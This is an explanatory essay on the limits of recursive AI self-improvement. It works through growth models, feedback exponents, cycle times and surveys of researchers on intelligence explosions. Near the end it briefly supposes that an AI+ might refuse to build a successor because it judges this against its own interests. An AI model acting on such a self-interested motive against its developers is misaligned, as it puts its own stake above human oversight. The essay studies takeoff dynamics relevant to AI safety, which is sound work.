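# Limits to AI self-improvement: whether intelligence can compound into a singularity, and whether self-awareness is required

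## The singularity argument and the objections to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become able to design better machines, which then do the same, and intelligence grows so fast that the future no longer resembles the past. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, for most of that time as speculation about machines nobody knew how to build. It became a practical matter in the 2020s because AI companies began using their own models to help make the next ones.

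Two objections are common. The first is that self-improvement will not compound, which would require each gain to raise the rate of later gains. On this view, AI's gains will come too slowly for a runaway or will stop at some obstacle. The second is that a machine cannot keep improving itself without self-awareness. A person can hold either view and still expect AI to overtake people at nearly everything.

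### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and that machines would design all the later ones. The argument for what happens next takes only a few sentences. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the essay that did most to spread the word "singularity", quotes them, and they come apart into these steps:

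1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

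Steps 1 to 3 hold up fairly well. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, so it should be able to design something better than itself, if there is anything better to find. But that yields only one better machine. An explosion needs a long series of them, in which the later gains don't shrink, the wait between them doesn't lengthen, and no necessary ingredient runs out. Good's passage gives no argument for any of this, only the word "unquestionably", which critics attack. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes the sentence to criticize it and identifies the assumption behind it, that intelligence can go on improving itself without rapidly diminishing returns. Returns diminish when each further unit of research effort yields a smaller improvement than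 the last.

Defenders of the argument have tried to fill this gap. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed the premise that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which he called the "proportionality thesis". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary since Good, includes this premise. It may be false, but it can be tested.

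### What the words mean

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop makes AI capability grow at an accelerating rate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) specifies that advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, so this is about as close to a standard definition as the field has.

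The singularity is the outcome of an intelligence explosion fast enough to break with earlier history. Vinge described it as a point past which people's old models of the world no longer work, and insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of it. Economists have preferred to define it by growth rates. In Cunningham's survey, William Nordhaus sets the threshold at economic growth of 20 percent a year, while Robin Hanson writes of a world economy that doubles every week to month. In mathematics, a singularity occurs when a quantity reaches infinity at a definite date, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require that. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

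This looseness helps explain some headlines of 2026. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk made the same claim. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of its "foothills". Altman explained that he meant a stretch of one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much milder than Vinge's break in history. Clark presumably meant only a beginning too, since in June he had co-written that AI could not yet build its own successors unaided.

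Writers disagree most about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sort current uses of the term by how much each requires of the feedback loop. Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use it for any feedback in which models' abilities help improve models. The commentator Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Clark, both of Anthropic, use it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

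Recursive self-improvement began long ago by the loosest of these definitions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, notes in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By the strictest definition, it had not happened when that article appeared in September 2026. Anthropic had just reported that its model Claude was leading 26 percent of the company's model research and development, with people still supervising. Whether progress accelerates depends on feedback strength, which is how much a given gain in AI capability raises the rate of further gains, set against how much harder further gains have become. The METR researchers have given up the term "recursive self-improvement" for technical purposes and ask about feedback strength directly. That seems wise, because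 the same laboratory may already meet one definition of the term and never meet another.

### How companies make a model, and where AI comes in

A present-day language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into a prediction. The numbers start out random. To train the network, a program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more likely. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, many of them from the internet. In a later phase, the model practices on math or programming problems, a computer checks its answers, and the program reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts.

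All this uses compute, the computing power that companies need to train, run and experiment on models. A training run at the largest scale can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and new hardware typically depends on manufacturing and construction that take years.

The rest is research. Someone has to decide how to arrange the network, what data to mix in what proportions, and how much to adjust the weights at each step. Theory settles few of these questions in advance, so a researcher has an idea, codes it, trains one small model with the change and another without, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher must still judge whether the advantage will survive in a model many times larger, and whether testing this is worth the compute. Skill at choosing experiments and judging which results to trust is called research judgement, or research taste. When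 the work succeeds, the company gets the same capability from less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

Much of this labour is reading, writing and programming, so AI can do some of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Models also produce training data, run experiments and, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. They can help design chips, but manufacturing the chips still takes time, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. That is why people pay attention to a feedback loop that involves only software.

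In the main scenario for AI self-improvement, a model helps to build its successor rather than rewriting itself as it runs. The term "self-improvement" is therefore slightly misleading, because the improvement happens from one model to the next. The successor may be a better researcher, and it may also be cheaper to run, so that the same chips support more copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once models reach expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

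### Three ways to deny the runaway

Chan and colleagues think the loop could well run away, but they list at least four frictions that work against it: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. The list includes two rather different denials of the singularity argument.

The objection from diminishing returns is that self-improvement will not accelerate. On this view, AI does improve AI, but each improvement makes the next so much harder to find that progress stays steady or fades, though it never has to stop. Someone who accepts this could see AI take over every job in an AI laboratory and still not expect an intelligence explosion.

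The other frictions support the claim that something will block the self-improvement loop. A bottleneck is an input that limits the whole process however plentiful the other inputs become. If a laboratory gained a million tireless researchers but no new chips, most of them might end up waiting for chips. The bottleneck can also be a missing ability, and research judgement is the usual candidate. Luuk places the bottleneck in the physical world, where no amount of intelligence can make experiments run faster. But Luuk grants that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error, so the objection applies less to AI research, which is mostly digital.

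The objection that diminishing returns will slow self-improvement needs different evidence from the objection that a bottleneck will block it. Diminishing returns should be visible in records of how much effort past improvements took, but a bottleneck may not appear in any record until AI has made everything else easy.

Another objection, which Chan and colleagues do not list, is that a system without self-awareness cannot run the self-improvement loop. It has some support in the older literature. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 definition of recursive self-improvement, the earliest in Cunningham's survey, concerns an AI designed for "self-understanding". In the same year, Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour. Vinge wrote that if nothing ever "woke up", the intellectual runaway would never come. Good's passage does not include this condition, and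 neither does the loop Chan and colleagues describe, in which models do research on other models.

The strength of this objection depends on what self-awareness means. It could mean phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Or it could mean self-knowledge, which is accurate information a system holds about its own states, abilities or workings, whether or not it is conscious. To improve itself, a machine might need self-knowledge but not phenomenal consciousness.

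In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, an article from the mid-2010s, the AI researcher Toby Walsh expects superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and says many colleagues do too, but rejects the idea that it will come from runaway self-improvement. Machines may well exceed human intelligence, but people might "have to program much of this painfully" themselves. The article argues that self-improvement may be too slow to run away or may be blocked. It sets machine consciousness aside as an objection to AI in general, with no special bearing on exponential growth.

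Walsh's singularity is hard to compare with the explosion described by Chan and colleagues in 2026 because the definitions differ. Walsh defines the singularity by exponential growth in intelligence, to orders of magnitude beyond the human level. Chan and colleagues take the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years as their baseline and count only a sharp departure from it as an explosion. Steady exponential progress that carried AI far past people would therefore refute Walsh but would not meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion. Walsh partly anticipates this problem, noting that exponential growth becomes a straight line if intelligence is measured on a logarithmic scale.

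### What AI researchers think

The best-known poll on the question, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), dates from May and June 2016. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. Some of them read a version of Good's argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely this was to be broadly correct, 12 percent answered "quite likely", 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely". The median answer to a separate question was a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of first beating them at every one.

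The question about Good's argument was conditional, and in 2016 the respondents thought the condition was far off. They estimated that an AI researcher's job would be automated in 80 to 124 years, depending on the region where they had studied.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares those answers with repeats of the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, of whom 299 judged the explosion argument. The median answer stayed in the "about even" band in all three surveys, even though the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved thirteen years closer between 2022 and 2023. Researchers seem able to change their forecasts for superhuman AI substantially without changing their view of the explosion argument.

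The 2023 participants also estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. They thought every input mattered, but that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or less progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If they are right, a lack of researchers, human or artificial, is not the main limit on AI progress. Chan and colleagues, however, argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed.

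*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a more recent and much smaller study, based on interviews. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, and each was interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes in August or September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing ever more advanced AI, faster each time, until the process sustains itself without people. They asked participants whether they expected this and which parts they doubted.

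Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 had technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 saw a severe risk while doubting that growth would be explosive. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff said they had seen old objections fail while working inside the companies. Sceptics said that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate.

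Field and colleagues chose their sample for variety, and partly from people who had published on the subject, so it can't be used to estimate what percentage of researchers hold a given view. It is more useful for showing what the doubts were about. Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues do not list lack of self-awareness among the constraints. The nearest thing to it came from a company researcher, who described the ability to evaluate and rank its own answers as a threshold that models had only recently begun to cross.

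## How growth must behave for a singularity

A feedback loop does not guarantee explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that most technologies arguably contribute to their own improvement. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and progress has been fast but steady. Whether a loop produces explosive growth depends on how much each gain speeds up the later ones.

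### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A be AI capability and t the time in years, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on A itself:

dA/dt = c·A^p

The left side is the speed at which A grows. The constant c scales that speed, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 1.4 when p = 0.5, by 2 when p = 1 and by 2.8 when p = 1.5.

Suppose A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. With p = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², so capability reaches 36 after ten years. With p = 1, it is A = e^t, or about 22,000 after ten years. With p = 1.5, it is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², so capability is 4 after one year, 400 after 1.9 years and 40,000 after 1.99 years. At two years the denominator reaches zero and capability becomes infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and growth of this shape is called hyperbolic.

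Gains compound in all three cases because each gain speeds up later ones, but the doubling times differ. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes about eight months. With p = 1.5, the first takes seven months and each later one takes 29 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
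|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 2.6 | 6.2 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | the same | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 4 | infinite | – | – |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows when capability A, growing at a rate of c·A^p per year, becomes infinite. If p is above 1 and capability starts at A₀, this happens after A₀^(1−p) / (c·(p − 1)) years. If p is 1 or less and c stays bounded, it never happens. Even with p above 1, it can take a long time. If p is 1.01 and A₀ and c are both 1, it takes a hundred years, and a smaller c makes it take longer.

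Chalmers's proportionality thesis most naturally corresponds to p = 1. If every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligence, growth is exponential, and the percentage gained each year stays constant. So even this premise, which defenders added to Good's argument, doesn't produce runaway growth unless something else makes the feedback loop stronger or faster.

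*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion as capability going to infinity in finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Capability will reach some limit first. A hyperbola could still be the best description of growth through many orders of magnitude, just as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that later levels off.

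### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent p combines two opposing effects, which the economist Charles Jones separated in a 1995 model of how research produces technology. In the same notation, with L for the amount of research labour, the model is:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^(1−β)

λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers, because some duplicate work or spend time coordinating. β (beta) is above 0 and represents how much harder new ideas are to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

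If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth. The number of researchers had to keep growing to maintain that pace.

AI changes this by making L depend on A. Let A measure the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI can do research as well as people. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to A, and substituting A for L gives:

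dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β, and the loop runs away if λ is greater than β. Economists often write the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p itself, so values of r from different papers are not always comparable.)

To see what the ratio means, suppose a laboratory doubles its research labour. Progress speeds up, but ideas become harder to find as A rises, until the extra difficulty cancels out the extra labour. By then A has doubled r times. AI labour rises along with A, so if r = 1.5, doubling the labour eventually produces 2.8 times as much labour, and the loop accelerates. If r = 2/3, it produces only 1.6 times as much, and each round achieves less than the last. This is why economists try to estimate r from the record of past research.

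The value of r alone does not determine how fast the runaway would be. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.5, p = 1.2 and, with c = 1, the singularity comes after five years. If λ = 0.06 and β = 0.04, with the same c, r is still 1.5, but p is only 1.02 and the singularity comes after fifty years.

This model also differs from the explosion Good had in mind. Ord notes that it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, in which the number of AI researchers keeps growing but none of them gets any cleverer. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The model also holds computing power fixed and assumes that research labour can substitute for it, which is contested.

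Another questionable assumption is that λ is constant. This implies that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much labour research can absorb at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve.

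If those tools improve at least as fast as the research labour grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, r must still be at least 1 for software alone to produce an explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish that one will happen. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to the usual evidence for it and to the forecasts of its timing.

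### Felten's counterexample

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten published a simple counterexample to Good's argument on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In it, a machine's ability to design other machines grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, so multiplying its intelligence by ten always adds the same amount to the speed of improvement. The equation becomes dA/dt = c·log A, and A grows roughly like t·log t, which is barely faster than a straight line. If c = 1 and A starts at 2.7 (at 1 it would never grow, because log 1 is zero), A is about 26 after ten years and about 500 after a hundred.

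Every machine in this example designs a better one, forever, and there is still no explosion, which refutes Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" follow. Felten concludes that the burden is on those who predict an explosion to explain why machine design would have strong enough returns.

The evidence that machine design has diminishing returns comes from chess. Elo ratings measure players' skill, and someone rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64 percent of the time. The best programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten found it "very plausible" that designing machines works the same way.

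Chess is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. On that measure, a player twice as strong as another has two-to-one odds of winning. The same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grew exponentially. Felten's hypothetical machine has the same problem. If A is a rating like Elo and grows like t·log t, the corresponding odds grow roughly like t^t, which is faster than exponential.

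Taking a logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, however, because the logarithm of a quantity reaches infinity exactly when the quantity does. So Felten's machine never reaches a singularity on either scale, though whether its progress seems slow depends on the scale. Some other changes of measure do make a singularity appear or vanish. In one of Ord's examples, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 percent, a finite value.

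Felten also warned against reading too much into exponential growth. A savings account at 1 percent interest grows exponentially without producing a "wealth explosion". Computing power improved about ten-billion-fold over several decades, which mattered a great deal but did not fundamentally change human existence. In the growth equation, both have p = 1 but very different values of c.

### Yudkowsky and the narrow range

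In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as investment. An AI can use its cognitive work to get faster computers or better algorithms, which let it do more cognitive work. He asks how large these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are.

The paper's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Yudkowsky uses a metaphorical k to sort views about AI into three scenarios.

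If k is below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Most problems become exponentially harder as the answers need to be better, so an AI that invests an amount of work w gets back only log(w), and reinvesting that adds almost nothing. With w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908, reinvestment raises it to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. This result is harsher than Felten's, which also involves a logarithm, because Felten's machine keeps working year after year, while this one has a fixed stock of work and can add only what it gets back.

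If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as smart people reinvested their gains, and in this scenario AI would join that process and gradually speed it up. If k is far above 1, the result is an explosion, which is what Yudkowsky expects. He thinks an AI could achieve most of it with better software and rented computing power, without waiting for new chip factories.

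The main evidence offered is human evolution. Natural selection did not seem to need ten times as long for each further improvement in our ancestors' brains. Yudkowsky infers that intelligence grew linearly, or moderately faster than linearly, with the total amount of selection. Unlike evolution, an AI that improves itself gets smarter as it works, so it should move along the same curve ever faster.

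In the growth equation, p depends on the shape of that curve. When the AI's own intelligence sets the rate of work, intelligence proportional to the total work done gives p = 1, and growth is exponential. If intelligence instead rises with the square of the total work, p = 1.5 and growth runs away. The linear reading therefore gives only the combustion scenario, at a pace set by c, and an explosion needs better than linear returns. Yudkowsky grants that selection pressure was probably increasing over the period, which would make the returns look better than they were. He also grants that the difficulty of engineering an AI almost certainly follows a different curve from the difficulty of evolving a brain.

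Yudkowsky's best-known claim in this area is that only a narrow range of returns would produce a slow takeoff. *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, collects several versions of the claim from older online posts, which call that range the "soft takeoff keyhole". The argument is that when improvement feeds back into itself, the process should either stall or accelerate explosively, and only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would produce something in between. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper calls these two outcomes "bottleneck or breakthrough" and adds, more cautiously, that the border between them "need not be wide".

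This is correct for the growth equation in the long run. Sustained exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, and any other value eventually leads to ever-longer doubling times or a singularity. But it is a poor guide over a few decades. With p = 0.9, the growth rate keeps falling, yet A still rises a thousandfold in ten years. If c is 0.1 per year instead of 1, A after ten years is 2.6 with p = 0.9, 2.7 with p = 1, and 2.9 with p = 1.1. Nobody could tell these apart with present measures of AI capability. The range of p that looks like steady progress for a human generation is narrow only if the pace is already fast.

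One post on the wiki argues separately that a self-improving AI will probably be either far too slow to notice or far too fast to follow, because human timescales are a tiny part of all possible timescales. This would be persuasive if the pace were picked at random. But AI research starts at a human pace because people do most of it, and AI takes over the work gradually, so at least the beginning of the process falls within the supposedly unlikely range.

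### How long each cycle takes

Fermi's reactor also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each cycle takes, which neither p nor k measures. When the chain reaction first sustained itself, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster with the same gain per cycle.

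Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the loop. The growth equation leaves it out because it assumes every gain feeds back immediately. In an AI laboratory, most gains feed back only through the next model, so capability rises in steps.

With p = 1.5, capability reached infinity at year two, but it stays finite if the feedback arrives only once a year. Each year, A then increases by A^1.5. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 4.8, 15, 76, 740, about 21,000 after six years and 3 million after seven. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability never reaches infinity because only a finite number of steps occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true however large the steps are, provided the cycle has a fixed length.

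For a singularity, the cycles have to get shorter. Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose AI researchers run on computers, and their work doubles the speed of computers in two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, so the singularity comes at the end of the fourth year.

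Ord proves that a stepwise process reaches a singularity if and only if the lengths of all its cycles add up to a finite time and capability grows without limit as the cycles go on. If the cycles take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each cycle multiplies capability by an enormous factor. If each cycle is half as long as the last, adding 1 to capability each time is enough.

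A minimum cycle time therefore rules out a singularity. Suppose Solomonoff's cycles can't get shorter than a month. They shrink from two years to one month in just under four years, and after that capability doubles every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of 4,096-fold a year. If the gain per cycle grows more than in proportion to capability, growth stays faster than exponential even at the minimum cycle time.

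Ord thinks the improvement cycles very likely have a minimum length. Some are short. An AI may take seconds to rewrite the software that organizes its own work, for example. But these short cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and would probably stop producing improvements if nothing else changed. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. In the trajectory Ord finds plausible, progress begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while AI shortens the cycles, settles into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

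This weakens the argument for a mathematical singularity but does little to rule out an intelligence explosion. Felten argued that growth can't literally become infinite and concluded that it can't be faster than exponential either, but Ord shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Capability growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after would fit a curve with no singularity, though many people would take it as a sign that one was approaching. Nobody can confirm or exclude a singularity from returns over a limited period without assuming what happens later. Even a loop that made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would deliver a decade of progress every year.

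### A loop that amplifies and then dies down

So far p has been constant, but it need not be. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models a loop whose strength changes as AI improves. Burtsev defines a "recursive reproduction number", R, which is similar to the number of new infections that each infection causes in an epidemic. A small gain in capability leads to a larger one in later cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

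R is a fraction whose numerator is the amount by which a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, multiplied by the share of that benefit that reaches the next model after testing, integration and training. The denominator is the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the whole benefit reaches the next model and capability is on a logarithmic scale, the numerator becomes λ and the denominator becomes β, so R equals r.

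The extra detail is useful when the two parts of the fraction move in different directions. In Burtsev's main example, capability runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of what the current kind of AI can achieve. As AI gets better, laboratories use more of its contributions, which raises R. But as capability approaches the limit, improvements become harder to find, which eventually lowers R to zero. R can therefore rise above 1, stay there for a while and fall back below it.

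Burtsev ran the model with several strengths of feedback, placing human-level general AI at 0.5 on the scale and superintelligence at 0.8:

| Feedback | Highest R | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 |
| Weak | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Moderate | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
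| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the moderate case, R starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 and falls below 1 again well before AI reaches the human level. The gains remain, so superintelligence arrives 71 years sooner than with no feedback, though without a dramatic takeoff. Even the weak loop, which never amplifies anything, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration and nobody has measured them. But a loop can stop amplifying progress and still have changed the outcome enormously. A scientific breakthrough that moved the limit outward could also start the amplification again.

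R is also different from speed. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing R. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and such a loop may at first look like ordinary progress. The delay between a gain and its return limits the amplification, much as in Ord's analysis. An initial gain can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however much research a laboratory does.

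Companies also learn from each other. Suppose that for every unit of improvement, each of two companies gets 0.7 units back through its own later work and 0.4 through the other's. Neither could sustain its growth alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, which an observer who checked each company separately would miss. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, a group of companies that share a lot but each have an R below 1 takes 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while a group of secretive companies with a stronger leader takes 6.1 years.

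### Weak loops that combine

The same reasoning applies across technologies, since AI research depends on chips as well as software and AI can help improve both. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one speeds up the others. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops outweighs diminishing returns.

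Suppose, as a simplified case, that there are only two technologies, software and chips, and that r is 0.6 for each, so neither could run away alone. If research labour doubles in both fields, software eventually becomes 1.5 times as efficient and chips 1.5 times as fast. The amount of AI labour depends on both, so it rises by 1.5 × 1.5, or about 2.3. This is more than the doubling that produced it, so the combined loop accelerates. In this case, the loop accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1.

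This makes the objection from diminishing returns harder to establish, because software, chips and investment together might exceed the threshold even if r is below 1 for software. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, an earlier, non-mathematical analysis, reached a similar view. It estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for AI improving its software, 65 percent for AI improving chip technology, and 80 percent for AI helping to produce more chips. It rates acceleration from all three together as even more likely. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements.

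The loops that Forethought considers strongest are also the slowest, because they depend on manufacturing and construction. By Ord's argument, a singularity in six years would require the length of each cycle to shrink towards zero within that time, which is hardly possible for anything that involves construction. Adding the chip loops therefore makes accelerating growth more likely, but the speed of manufacturing and construction would limit much of the extra acceleration.

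## Whether intelligence can build on itself

The growth equation treats AI capability as a single number and assumes that the speed of improvement depends on that number in some regular way. Good similarly assumed that a machine that outthinks people will also out-design them, as will each of its successors. Critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity, or that having more of it makes it easier to create more.

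### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument more carefully than Good had. "AI" there means a system at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
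3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also carries the rider "absent defeaters".

Premise 1 rests on the claims that the brain is a machine people should eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 depends on how people create AI. If they use a method they can easily improve, such as machine learning, improving it will produce AI+. Simulating a brain would not be enough, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original.

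In premise 3, intelligence builds on itself. Chalmers argues that if the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some amount, δ (delta), it can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. That system can do the same, and enough of these steps add up to AI++. Every step relies on the proportionality thesis, that design capacity rises in proportion to intelligence. The thesis might only need to hold for a hundred steps in one series of systems, and it doesn't have to hold forever or for every kind of system.

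Proportionate gains alone don't produce a runaway, as the growth equation shows. Chalmers bases "soon after" on a separate assumption that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than ours.

The rider also excludes a lot, because a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. A defeater may be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, or a motive. For example, people might forbid the work, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely to prevent a singularity. But if a lack of chips stalled the loop, that would arguably count as a defeater too, and the argument would still be sound. The argument therefore doesn't answer the objection from bottlenecks.

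Chalmers grants that the proportionality thesis could fail. A 10 percent gain in one generation might lead to 5 percent in the next, 2.5 percent in the one after, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level. The evidence for the thesis is thin. In its support, Chalmers suggests that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

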